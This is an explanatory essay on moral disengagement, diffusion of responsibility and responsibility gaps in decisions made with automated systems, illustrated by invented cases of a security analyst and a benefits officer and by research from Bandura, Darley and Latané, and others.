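# Moral disengagement and diffusion of responsibility in decisions made through automated systems

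## What are moral disengagement, diffused responsibility and the responsibility gap?

In psychology, moral disengagement is the set of mental steps by which people act against their own moral standards without blaming themselves. Diffusion of responsibility is the feeling of being less responsible because several parties contributed to an act or could have prevented it. A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone should answer although nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist. All three come up when an automated system contributes to a decision that goes wrong. They are easy to confuse because the people involved tend to say much the same thing each time ("it wasn't really me"), so an invented case helps to distinguish them.

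An analyst works the night shift in the security team of a health insurer. Her screen lists alerts about possible problems on the company's network, and an AI tool from an outside vendor rates each one. At 2:40 a.m., an alert shows that an account normally used only for backups has logged in to a file server from an unfamiliar laptop. The tool rates it harmless. She has 400 alerts to clear in eight hours, or 72 seconds for each, and she closes this one without opening the login record. The login came from an intruder, who copies the medical files of the insurer's customers nine days later.

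At the inquiry the analyst points to the rating. Her manager points to the analyst, who had the authority to overrule it. The company's directors point to the vendor, which sold them the tool for exactly this job. The vendor's lawyers point back to the company, because the contract describes the ratings as advice and leaves every decision to the customer's staff. (The intruder is responsible for the theft in any version of the story. The quarrel is over the failure to stop it.)

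### Felt, attributed and warranted responsibility

The question of whether the analyst was responsible has at least three meanings. Felt responsibility is how responsible she judges herself to be. She may lie awake over the customers, or she may think of the breach as something the tool did. Attributed responsibility is how responsible her manager, the customers or the newspapers judge her to be. Warranted responsibility is how responsible she is, regardless of what she or anyone else thinks. No survey can settle this, since every respondent could be mistaken. Settling it requires an argument about what she did, what she could have done and what she knew.

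The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* draws a similar distinction. Being responsible depends on a person's capacities and on whether their conduct arose from those capacities in the right way. Holding someone responsible is a response to that person, usually blame. People can blame others too much or too little, and they can do the same with themselves. Computers add a reason to expect such mistakes. The encyclopedia's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that a person who acts through a machine at a distance may never meet the people affected or see what happens to them, which can lower the person's sense of responsibility. The analyst has never met a customer, which may explain how she feels but has no obvious bearing on what she owes them.

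The word "responsible" has further meanings that confuse an inquiry like the insurer's. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, separates them with the example of a scientist carrying a glass tube of toxin. If a fly gets in her eye and makes her stumble, and colleagues die as a result, she is causally responsible for the deaths, but few people would condemn her. If she drops the tube because she wants them dead, she is also morally responsible, which makes her an appropriate target for disapproval or punishment, even if none follows. In both cases she also has a role responsibility, meaning the duties of her job, such as checking her tubes for cracks. The insurer's AI tool certainly has causal responsibility for the missed intrusion, but saying "the AI did it" establishes only that kind of responsibility.

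### How the three come apart

In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999), the psychologist Albert Bandura attributed ordinary moral restraint to self-sanctions. People monitor their own conduct, compare it with standards they have adopted, and hold back from violating those standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they do. This expectation restrains them only when something activates it. Bandura described eight mechanisms, from sanitised language to dehumanising the victim, that keep it inactive without changing the person's standards.

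Suppose the analyst believes that nobody should close an alert about a server full of medical records without looking at it, yet she has just closed one that way and feels no guilt. As she sees it, the tool cleared the alert and she only pressed the button. This is displacement of responsibility, in which a person treats their own act as the doing of someone or something else. Bandura wrote about human authorities, especially ones who accept responsibility for what follows, which a rating tool cannot do. Whether people displace responsibility onto machines as readily as onto a boss is a question that experiments have to answer.

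Or suppose the analyst thinks of everyone else involved. The tool rated the alert, the day shift reviews a sample of closed alerts, and the network team should have blocked the laptop in the first place. Her own share of the responsibility now looks small to her. Bandura named division of labour, group decisions and collective action as ways in which responsibility diffuses like this, and wrote, "When everyone is responsible, no one really feels responsible." Diligent employees can feel this way too. Bandura separated duty to one's superiors from accountability for the effects of one's actions. The analyst can take her duty very seriously, and may be rather proud of having cleared all 400 alerts, while feeling nothing about the effects.

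In her case, disengagement and diffusion can easily occur together, but each can also occur without the other. If an analyst working alone, without a tool, knows she ought to open the record but tells herself that nobody would bother to steal from a backup server, she has disengaged by playing down the consequences. Responsibility has not diffused, because nobody else contributed, and there is no responsibility gap, because she is plainly responsible.

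In another case, she has the tool and a colleague who reviews her work, and she checks the login record as procedure requires. The intruder has forged it well enough to deceive her. The colleague spots the forgery but can't be bothered to report it. Afterwards she feels only slightly responsible, because the tool and her colleague also assessed the alert. Her responsibility has diffused, but she has not morally disengaged, because she broke none of her own standards. Again there is no responsibility gap, because the colleague is responsible.

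It is harder to construct a case that has a responsibility gap but neither moral disengagement nor diffused responsibility. Suppose the tool learned from millions of earlier alerts to treat this pattern as harmless, no test anyone could reasonably have run would have exposed the flaw, and the tool closed the alert before anyone saw it. The analyst is distraught and blames herself entirely. The newspapers also blame her, because her name is on the roster. Felt and attributed responsibility are both high, but neither she nor anyone else may meet the conditions for warranted responsibility. Andreas Matthias, who introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* (2004), thought that learning machines create such cases, but other philosophers deny it.

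*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes a responsibility gap from two more ordinary situations in which there seems to be nobody to blame. In the first, someone is responsible but we don't know who, as when a person steps in chewing gum on the pavement and cannot find out who dropped it. The second is what philosophers call the problem of many hands, where so many people contributed to a harm that it is very hard to say who is responsible for what, and to what degree. The chapter's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another person had not checked them, and the designers had given the ship poor safeguards, so several people were responsible. The inquiry as first described looks like a problem of many hands rather than a responsibility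 gap. The analyst, the manager, the directors and the vendor probably share responsibility, and the fact that each can point to another shows only that their shares are hard to work out.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually give two conditions for moral responsibility. The control condition is that the person had enough control or freedom in acting. The knowledge, or epistemic, condition is that the person was aware of what they were doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient. Some lists have three conditions because they split control into a causal link to the outcome and the freedom to choose. According to the entry's notes, some philosophers instead treat knowledge as part of control. The usual two conditions are enough for the analyst's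 case.

Control comes in degrees, and more than one person can have it at once. She had some control over the alert, because she could have passed it on instead of closing it, and a colleague would then have looked at the login. But she had 72 seconds, a limit she hadn't chosen. If she could open the records for only a few dozen alerts a night, she had less control over any particular one than her choice of two options suggests, and the manager who set the workload had a good deal of control over how many intruders would get through. In the version where the tool closes the alert before she sees it, she has no control over that alert.

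It is harder to judge whether the analyst knew enough to be blamed. The encyclopedia gives the example of a man called John, who presses a wall button in a gym and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, so that she falls and breaks her arm. To be blamed, John might have to be aware of four things: what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences, and the fact that he could do something else. If he thought the button was a light switch, he lacked the first kind of awareness. The analyst knew that she was closing an alert unread and that she could have opened it, but she did not believe that there was an intruder. Philosophers disagree about how specifically a person must foresee the consequences. On the stricter view, she would have had to think of something like the theft of the files. On the looser view, she only had to realise that closing a genuine alert could hurt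 someone, which a security analyst would almost certainly have realised.

Ignorance does not always excuse a person. John might have thrown away the booklet that explained the equipment, or walked past a sign above the button. Most philosophers think that if he is to blame for not knowing, he can be to blame for the broken arm. The same reasoning applies to the analyst if she never read the vendor's warning that the ratings are poor for backup accounts, and to her manager if he read it and did not pass it on. Some philosophers argue, however, that skipping the warning is itself blameworthy only if she knew at the time that she was doing wrong. If she did not, her blame must rest on some earlier fault, which has to meet the same condition, and so on. Critics object that this argument would excuse a great many people whom common sense blames.

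The case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, shows how hard it can be to say what someone should have known. In the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses and contributed to the deaths of three. One of its operators testified that she had become used to its cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she failed to notice when the machine was about to deliver an overdose. She could be faulted for not looking, but the designers had built a machine whose warnings gave her little reason to.

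Even if the analyst is found not to be to blame, she may still have to explain herself. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes blameworthiness, which makes someone a fitting target of resentment or indignation, from answerability, which is an obligation to give one's reasons. Anyone who took part in the decision can owe the inquiry an explanation before anybody has shown that they were at fault.

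### Adviser, delegate and overseen system

Who has control and knowledge depends on the job the machine does. *Bad machines corrupt good morals* (Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan) lists four social roles through which a machine can affect ethical behaviour: role model, adviser, partner and delegate. For decisions like the analyst's, the adviser and the delegate matter most, along with a third role from the literature on supervising automation.

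In the original case, the tool only produces a rating. Nothing happens until the analyst clicks to act on it, so that click is the moment to examine.

Suppose instead that the manager instructs the tool to close every low-rated alert about backup accounts. The tool is now a delegate, and the manager is its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. No human looks at the fatal alert, so the moment to examine is when the manager gave the instruction. Baum and colleagues stress that delegating to staff is different, because a subordinate picks up from training and conversation what the manager cares about, and the manager can ask whether they understand why it matters. None of this works reliably with an AI agent, so the principal has to spell out in advance what a colleague would take for granted.

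In the third arrangement, an autonomous system investigates alerts. It decides which records to fetch, cuts laptops off from the network and closes cases, while the analyst watches and can correct or stop it. This is human oversight, which Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes a central safeguard for high-risk systems. A human is "in the loop" when the system waits for approval and "on the loop" when it proceeds unless someone intervenes. The system may take dozens of small steps an hour. If the analyst approves every step, there is little point in having it, but if she reviews only the overall pattern, some harms will be discovered too late. Any lapse on her part will probably be a failure to act at some point in a long shift, so there will be no click to identify it. The line between a delegate and an overseen system is not sharp, since someone also gave the autonomous system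 its task. They differ in how much the machine decides for itself and whether a person has the job of watching it.

### Misuse and negligence

Misuse is the deliberate use of a tool for a harmful or forbidden purpose. The analyst has meant no harm so far, but it would be misuse if she had marked the login as harmless because the intruder was paying her, or if she had turned the company's security tools on a former employer's network. Negligence is harm done by failing to take the care that one's role requires, without intending the harm. The scientist with the toxin commits misuse if she drops the tube on purpose, and is negligent if she never checked it for cracks. If she drops it because a fly gets in her eye, it is neither misuse nor negligence.

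The philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that people react very differently to the same injury when it is an accident than when it comes from contemptuous disregard or a wish to injure. Disregard is hard to classify because it falls between the other two. An analyst who knows that one in fifty "harmless" ratings is wrong and closes everything anyway does not want a breach, so she is negligent by the definition above, but many people would judge her more harshly than someone who was merely tired.

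Negligence also depends on what counts as proper care, and people may not yet have agreed on that for a new technology. The encyclopedia's entry on computing describes a programmer who released an experimental worm, a program that copies itself, onto the early internet, where it spread much faster than he expected. Worms were relatively new then, so it was a fair question whether he had been negligent at all, though nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse today. The same question applies to people who use AI tools that rate alerts or act on them.

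Misuse and negligence also differ in how much they depend on moral disengagement. Someone who takes a bribe to let an intruder in knows what they are doing, and if they have any standard against it, they will need some way to avoid self-reproach. A careless analyst may not need one, because she may have followed the tool's rating without checking it enough, a tendency known as automation bias, and never noticed that she was breaking her own standard. An observer would see no difference between her click and that of a colleague who noticed and told himself that the tool had decided.

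## How do people do wrong without blaming themselves?

A driver reversing out of a parking space scrapes the car next to hers, and nobody sees. She believes people who damage someone's property should own up. According to Bandura's account of self-sanctions, she will leave a note if she notices what she has done, judges it by that standard, and expects to feel ashamed if she drives off (or good about herself if she doesn't).

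Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, contrasted this account with theories in which a conscience or superego constantly monitors behavior. They rejected the idea of constant monitoring, so in their view the same person, with the same standards, can behave well one day and badly the next. They also distinguished self-sanctions from social sanctions, the censure or punishment a person expects from others. Nobody saw the driver, so if she wants to leave, she has only her own disapproval to deal with. She can change how she thinks about the act, her own part in it, the damage, or the owner of the other car ("he was parked over the line"). She can do this while still believing that people should own up, and she would be furious if someone did the same to her.

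### The eight mechanisms

Bandura placed eight mechanisms at those four points. Three change how a person sees the conduct itself. In moral justification, the person sees the harmful act as serving a worthy purpose, as when someone lies to keep a friend out of trouble. Euphemistic labelling gives the act a milder name, such as "borrowing" for taking a bicycle without asking. Advantageous comparison sets the act beside something worse, so that pocketing a little money looks trivial next to stealing a lot. Bandura and colleagues considered this group the most effective, because someone who believes a harm serves a good cause can be proud of it as well as free of guilt.

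Two mechanisms obscure agency, the person's own part in what happened. A boy who helps smash a window displaces responsibility if he says his friends pressured him, and diffuses it if he says he only kept watch while the others threw stones. The best-known evidence for displacement comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter ordered people to give someone what they believed were painful electric shocks. Bandura and colleagues pointed out that this obedience depended on the experimenter being in the room, repeating the orders and absolving the participants of responsibility. People largely ignored or evaded orders he gave from a distance, and most refused if they could see the victim or had to inflict the pain directly.

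Those limits make it hard to predict what happens when a machine replaces the experimenter. Displacing responsibility onto software should be harder because software does not supervise people in person. But software also often keeps the victim out of sight and makes the harm indirect, which should make displacement easier.

At the third point, the outcome, people ignore, minimise or distort the harm. Someone who teases another person, for example, says it "doesn't really hurt". People also forget selectively. In experiments that Bandura and colleagues cite, people who had been about to do something harmful remembered what they had heard about its benefits better than what they had heard about its damage.

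The last two mechanisms concern the victim. Dehumanisation means seeing the victim as lacking human qualities, as when a schoolboy decides that a classmate who behaved like a "worm" does not deserve decent treatment. Attribution of blame means treating the harm as the victim's own fault, as when a thief reasons that people who leave their things lying around deserve to lose them. Bandura and colleagues used the thief example to argue against a rival explanation from attribution theory, that blaming victims matters because it makes people angry with them. The thief can excuse himself without being angry with anybody.

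All eight mechanisms can appear around one automated decision. Suppose a benefits officer stops a family's payments because software has flagged their claim as probable fraud. She believes someone should read the file before a family loses money, but she has not read it.

| Mechanism | What the officer might say (invented) |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | "Every false claim we stop leaves more for people who need it." |
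| Euphemistic labelling | "I haven't cut them off. They're in automated review." |
| Advantageous comparison | "My last office stopped payments on anonymous tips. At least this uses data." |
| Displacement of responsibility | "The software flagged it. I just process the flags." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "The software scores it, I suspend it, appeals checks it. It isn't really down to me." |
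| Ignoring or distorting consequences | "If it's a mistake, they'll have the money back in no time." |
| Dehumanisation | "I don't see families. I see high-risk cases." |
| Attribution of blame | "If they'd filled in the form properly, it wouldn't have flagged them." |

Several of these remarks could be true. The software did flag the claim, and an appeals team may well check it. The remarks become disengagement when the officer uses them to avoid blaming herself for something that violates her own standards, and a listener can't tell from the words alone whether she is doing that.

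### Measuring the excuses

Bandura and colleagues wrote 32 statements, four for each mechanism, to find out how readily people accept such excuses. They gave them to 799 pupils aged 10 to 15 at four schools near Rome. One statement was "Teasing someone does not really hurt them"; another defended hitting obnoxious classmates as giving them "a lesson". Pupils marked their agreement on a three-point scale, and the researchers added up the answers. They also asked the pupils, their mothers, their teachers and their classmates how each child behaved.

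Pupils who accepted more of the excuses behaved worse. Among the older ones, the correlation with self-reported delinquency, such as theft, lying and truancy, was .45, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It fell to .27 when their mothers reported the delinquency. Part of the difference may come from mothers not knowing everything their children did. Part may come from some pupils being more willing than others to admit both to delinquency and to accepting the excuses, which would raise the self-reported correlation. According to the theory, disengagement switches off the guilt people expect to feel, but the correlation between accepting the excuses and expected guilt was only −.18.

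The correlation with delinquency also differed between the four points: .42 for excuses about the conduct, .39 for the victim, .21 for the outcome and .19 for agency. For aggression, the correlation with agency excuses was .16. This is a problem for applying the theory to automation, because the agency excuses, displacement and diffusion of responsibility, are the ones that automation most obviously makes available.

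There are reasons not to rely too heavily on those figures. The conduct score came from twelve statements and the agency score from eight, and longer scales are usually more reliable. The victim score also came from eight, however, so length can't fully explain the difference. Playgrounds have little division of labour and few people giving orders. Bandura and colleagues also found that disowning responsibility was among the excuses pupils accepted most widely, and an excuse that well-behaved children also accept does little to distinguish them from the others.

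The wording is also a problem, because all eight statements on displacement and diffusion concern whether somebody deserves blame, for example a child who had a small part in what a group did. They therefore measure how much responsibility pupils assign to people, while the theory is about how responsible people feel for their own acts. A pupil could be lenient towards other children in gangs and very hard on himself. He could also be right that a small part deserves less blame, and the scale would then count a reasonable moral judgement as disengagement.

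Later scales used the same design for other groups. Celia Moore and colleagues introduced a short one for employees in 2012, in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*. Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship Between Fear of COVID-19 and Online Aggressive Behavior*, gave a 26-item version to 2,799 Chinese college students, with statements such as "Insults don't really hurt anyone". Scores correlated at .41 with self-reported aggression online. But the average aggression score was 1.05 on a scale where 1 meant "never", so nearly all the students reported little or no aggression, and the correlation depends on small differences among them.

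Some researchers tie the statements to one specific act. *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, a survey about breaking security rules at work, included "It is alright to share a password to get work done". It sorted the eight mechanisms into three groups, which correlated at .86 to .89, so an employee who accepted one kind of excuse generally accepted the others. Statistical tests still favoured treating the eight as distinct, whereas the Roman pupils' answers had formed a single factor. A questionnaire can therefore show that someone is inclined to make excuses, but it cannot easily show whether displacement or diffusion was decisive in a particular case.

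It is also unclear how much people can report about their own disengagement. If the benefits officer fully believes her excuse, she will not report it as an excuse. Researchers can partly solve this by asking whether she agrees with general statements, since she can endorse an excuse without recognising it as one. Ratings by other people help to check her behaviour. Neither method shows that she had the excuse in mind when she stopped the payments.

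By 2022 there were enough workplace studies of moral disengagement for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, examined the personal dispositions and working conditions that precede disengagement, and its relationship to misconduct, voluntary helpfulness, task performance and the intention to quit. They also tested Bandura's explanation that disengagement leads to misconduct by weakening the moral thinking that would otherwise restrain it. Pooling reduces the effect of chance in single samples, but it does not correct a weakness the samples share, as when the employees in each sample report both their own excuses and their own misconduct.

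### Execution teams

Prison executions divide a lethal task among many people, most of whom presumably believe that killing is wrong. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) compared three groups of staff at penitentiaries in three Southern US states: execution teams, support teams who comforted the victims' families and the condemned inmate, and guards who had no part in executions. According to the newspaper La Nación, the study's questionnaire had 19 statements, including that murderers have lost the right to life and that modern executions minimise suffering.

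The execution teams scored highest on moral, social and economic justifications, on disavowing personal responsibility and on dehumanisation. The support teams rejected such views most firmly, and the uninvolved guards less firmly. The Death Penalty Information Center (2006) wrote in a summary that disengagement rises the closer staff are to the execution, but in these results the support teams were closer to it than the uninvolved guards and disengaged less. The type of work seems to have mattered more than how close it was to the execution.

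In an encyclopedia entry, *Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, Bandura described how an execution team divides its work. One member straps down the inmate's left leg, another the right leg, two more each take an arm and one side of the torso, and a fifth secures the head. They take pride in doing it properly. A guard at California's San Quentin prison who had strapped down the legs in 126 executions said, "I wasn't the executioner."

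People also pass responsibility from one institution to another. One member of an execution team said that the decision belonged to "the judges and juries". In research by Craig Haney that Bandura summarises, jurors thought the sentencing instructions compelled their verdict and expected appeal judges to make the final decision. They also doubted that the execution would take place. A retiring warden thought there would be fewer executions if jurors had to draw straws to decide who would carry them out.

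Bandura concluded that splitting up the execution procedure builds a low sense of responsibility into the system. The evidence supports this less directly than he suggests, because Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo compared execution teams with other prison staff, not with a person who carried out an execution alone. Unlike the other staff, the teams shared a task and that task was killing someone. Either difference could explain why they disclaimed responsibility.

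A deeper objection is that some executioners may have had nothing to disengage from. A man who sincerely thinks capital punishment is right does not violate his own standards by helping to carry it out. One team member said he would stop if he felt it was against his morals and the Bible. On the questionnaire, his belief that murderers forfeit their lives would count as disengagement, but many people with no connection to prisons hold the same belief simply as a view about punishment.

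Bandura can reply that the work seems to shape the views. According to his entry, support staff moved from rejecting disengagement towards accepting it as they took part in more executions. But those who hate the work may leave, so the experienced staff may be the ones who minded it least. Bandura also observed that support staff hear the victims' families describe the murders. Someone can change their mind about the death penalty after hearing that without making excuses for themselves.

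Better evidence for his account comes from people who noticed that they had stopped feeling disturbed. The first execution disturbed one staff member, but the next two or three did not. "It affected me that it didn't affect me," he said. He evidently still thought that taking part in a death ought to trouble him, so he had kept his moral standard even though the self-sanction had stopped.

### Before the act or after it?

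Disengagement can let people do harm only if it comes before the act. It may instead only make them feel better afterwards, which would not explain why they acted. Bandura and colleagues could not determine the order in the Roman study, because they measured excuses and behaviour within a few days of each other. They tested a model in which an aggressive temperament produced both the excuses and the misconduct, and it fitted the data badly. Their preferred model fitted well, but a good fit doesn't establish whether the excuses came before the misconduct.

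To establish the direction of cause, Bandura and colleagues turned to laboratory experiments, in which people behaved more aggressively after researchers displaced or diffused responsibility, dehumanised the victim or used sanitised language. The order is clear because the researchers changed the situation before they measured the harm. But as Bandura and colleagues acknowledged in the same paper, these earlier researchers had no measure of disengagement and so presumed that it explained the effect. The experiments connect situations to harm and the surveys connect disengagement to harm, but neither follows one person from the situation through disengagement to the harmful act.

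In *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement*, Tillman, Gonzalez and colleagues (2018) argued that people disengage at both stages. They asked business students to imagine that a drunken friend, Pat, phones late on the night before an exam and asks them to walk a mile to a party and drive Pat's car home. The student refuses, thinking that the partygoers can get home safely. Participants explained the refusal in their own words and rated their guilt and shame. They then learned what had happened to Pat and again answered questions about guilt, shame and disengagement. Among 182 respondents, Tillman and colleagues found that the consequences provoked negative emotions and that people then disengaged to cope with them.

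The second half of that finding is more convincing than the first. Participants gave their first explanation after reading that they had already refused, so it too was an excuse after the event. The researchers also used these explanations to check that participants had used a mechanism, so it is less surprising that they had. No participant actually left a friend stranded. Still, the study shows how easily people can produce reasons for a decision that somebody else wrote for them.

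*Machiavellian Ways to Academic Cheating* (Barbaranelli, Farnese and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that followed students over time. Its results suggest that moral disengagement made cheating easier, and that cheating made later disengagement easier. If so, an excuse that a student invents to feel better after cheating is already available before the next exam. The question of whether disengagement is a cause or an excuse then makes sense only for a particular act, and for the first act it could still have been just an excuse.

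The loop also makes inquiries harder to interpret. When the benefits officer says that the software decided, that may be the thought that let her press the button or one that occurred to her only when the family complained, and she would use the same words either way. To tell which, investigators would need a record from before the complaint, such as a message to a colleague or a note on the file.

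### A disposition or a response to the situation?

Bandura called disengagement "selective" because people switch it on for some acts and not others. His scale nevertheless gives each person one total score, as if it measured a stable disposition. The Roman results partly fit that reading. Boys scored higher than girls, mainly because they more readily justified harm, renamed it and dehumanised victims, and family income and status made no difference. But a disposition can't easily explain why support staff change their views as they attend more executions. A questionnaire given once can't show whether the same person would answer differently after a month in another job.

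Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct?*, distinguished a person's general tendency to disengage morally (the trait) from disengagement on a particular occasion (the state). People with a stronger trait felt less guilt and less emotional exhaustion when they also disengaged after the misconduct. The trait alone may therefore not be enough to prevent guilt, and the person may have to make the excuse again after the act. This fits Bandura's original idea quite well. A high score on a trait scale is thus a poor substitute for evidence about what someone thought at the time.

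An employer can also supply the excuse. *The Suspension of Morality in Organisations* (Fida et al., 2024) treats moral disengagement as something that organisations as well as individuals can exhibit. Its examples include the US$90 million that Facebook paid to settle a lawsuit over tracking users who had logged out, and the US$26 billion settlements over the American opioid epidemic. Many employees contributed to the conduct behind each, in ways that served their organisation's goals. A personality test would not detect the employer's influence if everyone at work already described the practice in the same harmless terms. The benefits officer, for example, may have picked up the term "automated review" from the screen.

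That extension is risky, because "the organisation disengaged" can become another way of saying that nobody in particular did. But describing how a workplace makes an excuse available doesn't mean accepting it as a defence, and the manager who chose the wording on the screen still has their own standards.

### The older theory of neutralisation

The idea that wrongdoers keep their standards and find ways around them predates Bandura. In the 1950s the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza noticed that young delinquents often felt guilty, admired honest people and considered some people off limits as victims. These observations were hard to reconcile with the prevailing view that delinquents had adopted a criminal morality of their own. Sykes and Matza proposed that they neutralised ordinary morality for the occasion in five ways: they denied responsibility, denied the injury, claimed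 that the victim deserved it, condemned those who condemned them, or appealed to a higher loyalty such as friendship.

Bandura's theory of moral disengagement overlaps with Sykes and Matza's neutralisation theory, as the survey of security stress set out. Moral justification resembles the appeal to higher loyalties, and distorting the consequences resembles denial of injury. Displacement and diffusion of responsibility both correspond to denial of responsibility. Advantageous comparison has no counterpart in neutralisation theory. According to the survey's supplement, Bandura's theory was chosen partly for this reason and partly because it gives more weight to a person's surroundings, while Sykes and Matza's is rooted in individual psychology. Even so, some of the survey's questions closely resemble those that earlier researchers wrote to measure neutralisation.

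The older theory has faced the same challenge about timing. The criminologist Travis Hirschi asked whether offenders develop these techniques before or after they offend. Later research on committed street offenders raised a different problem, because some found their crimes attractive and felt no guilt to neutralise. This limits Bandura's theory too. Its defenders can fairly answer that it was only ever about people who have a standard against what they are doing, but then anyone who applies it has to show that the person held such a standard. For example, calling the benefits officer's remarks disengagement requires showing that she thought someone should read the file.

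For decisions made with machines, the most useful difference is that Bandura separates displacement of responsibility from diffusion. Sykes and Matza would class both "the software flagged it" and "three of us handled it" as denials of responsibility. Bandura would call the first displacement and the second diffusion, and the two depend on different features of the office. Without the appeals team, the officer would have fewer people to share responsibility with, but she could still say the software made the decision. Surveys in which people accept all the excuses together can't show whether this distinction matters in practice. An experiment could, by changing who shares the decision and keeping everything else the same.

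## Why do people feel less responsible when a decision is shared or passed on?

If a benefits office starts requiring two officers to sign each suspension of a family's payments, an officer who used to decide alone will probably feel less responsible for each one. She may have less influence, because her colleague can now block a suspension she has approved. She may know less, if each of them reads only half the file. She may expect less blame when a family complains. Or she may only have gained an excuse ("he signed it too"), which she could use even if he signs everything she gives him.

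An officer who has less control or knowledge may be right to feel less responsible, but expecting less blame or having an excuse does not justify that feeling. It therefore matters which of these factors causes it. Researchers have studied shared and delegated decisions since the 1960s, but nearly all their experiments changed several of these factors at once.

### A seizure over the intercom

In 1964 a man murdered Kitty Genovese in New York. The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched from their apartments and that none had called the police. Later researchers have questioned that account, but it led Darley and Latané to suspect that each witness had held back because the others were there, rather than out of apathy. They tested this explanation in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968).

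Darley and Latané timed how long students took to leave a room and tell someone that another student was apparently having a seizure, and varied how many other people they believed were listening. Each student sat alone with headphones and a microphone, expecting to discuss college life with other students over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, choke and beg for help.

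| Listeners, including the participant | Reported before the victim fell silent | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Darley and Latané gave three reasons why people might be less likely to get help when others are present. The pressure to act doesn't fall on anyone in particular, and the blame for doing nothing is spread across the group. Someone who can't hear the others may also assume that one of them has already gone for help, so her own report would add nothing.

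Darley and Latané did not measure how responsible participants felt, but inferred it from how long they took to get help. Participants in the larger groups said they had been aware of the other listeners but that it made no difference to what they did. Many of those who never left their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they didn't seem to have excused themselves from responsibility. Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding what to do.

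The basic result has held up, with exceptions. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies from the 1960s to 2010 and found that people helped less when others were present, by about a third of a standard deviation, but that the reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies. In an experiment described in The Psychologist, Fischer's team staged an attack on a woman. When the attacker was small and skinny, 50% of people sitting alone went to help, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%. Obvious danger leaves less doubt about whether anyone needs help, so part of the bystander effect may come from that doubt. But a second person is also useful backup against a large attacker, which would offset the effect without removing it.

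Victims usually get help even when many people are watching. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, for example by blocking an aggressor or consoling the victim, and the odds that someone would intervene rose with each extra bystander. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. Philpot and colleagues acknowledged that the footage can't show whether the rest would have acted if they had been alone.

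More people also means more potential helpers, and in the seizure experiment this almost offsets each person's lower likelihood of helping. If five listeners act independently and each has a 31% chance of reporting in time, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, compared with 85% for a lone listener. The larger group mainly delayed help. Darley and Latané calculated that the victim had about a 50% chance of getting help within 45 seconds from a lone listener, and no chance from a group of five. A second signature at the benefits office involves a similar tradeoff. Either officer can save a family's payments by refusing to sign, but if each reads less carefully because of the other, the family may be no safer than with one officer.

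### Sharing and delegating harm

In 1975 Bandura, Underwood and Fromson tested whether sharing responsibility affects people who inflict harm as well as those who fail to act, for example by not reporting a seizure. They had students supervise groups of decision-makers and punish bad decisions with what the students believed were electric shocks, choosing the strength each time. Some students were individually responsible for the shock, while others were told that the group would receive the average of the levels set by several supervisors. The students also overheard remarks that described the group in humanising, neutral or dehumanising terms.

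Students chose stronger shocks when they shared responsibility. They also chose stronger shocks when they had heard the group receiving them described in dehumanising terms, and this had the larger effect. When the group was described in humanising terms, students were lenient whether or not they shared responsibility.

Besides changing how responsible each supervisor feels, averaging reduces his influence on the shock. If three supervisors' settings count equally, each one moves the final shock by only a third as much. A supervisor who expected the others to choose low settings might choose a high one to reach the shock he would have given alone. Averaging also hides whose setting caused the harm, which lowers the blame he can expect. The experiment therefore supports Bandura's prediction but does not show that a weaker self-sanction was the reason.

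Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, came closer to isolating expected blame, using money instead of shocks. Each group of four students had 20 points to divide, worth 3 Swiss francs each. One student, the dictator, could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair split of 9 points each for himself and a second student and 1 point each for the other two, the receivers. He could also delegate the choice to the second student, who then had to make it. In some sessions, one receiver could spend a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

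Without punishment, 17% of dictators delegated and 66% chose the unfair split themselves. With punishment, 56% delegated and only 17% chose the unfair split themselves. The receivers' average punishments after an unfair split explain why delegating was attractive:

| Who or what chose the unfair split | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second student |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
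| The second student, after delegation | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after delegation (separate sessions) | 2.98 | 0.68 |

After punishment, a dictator who delegated to the second student could expect 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split directly and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Among other students who played ten rounds, the delegation rate rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, and receivers did not learn to punish delegators more.

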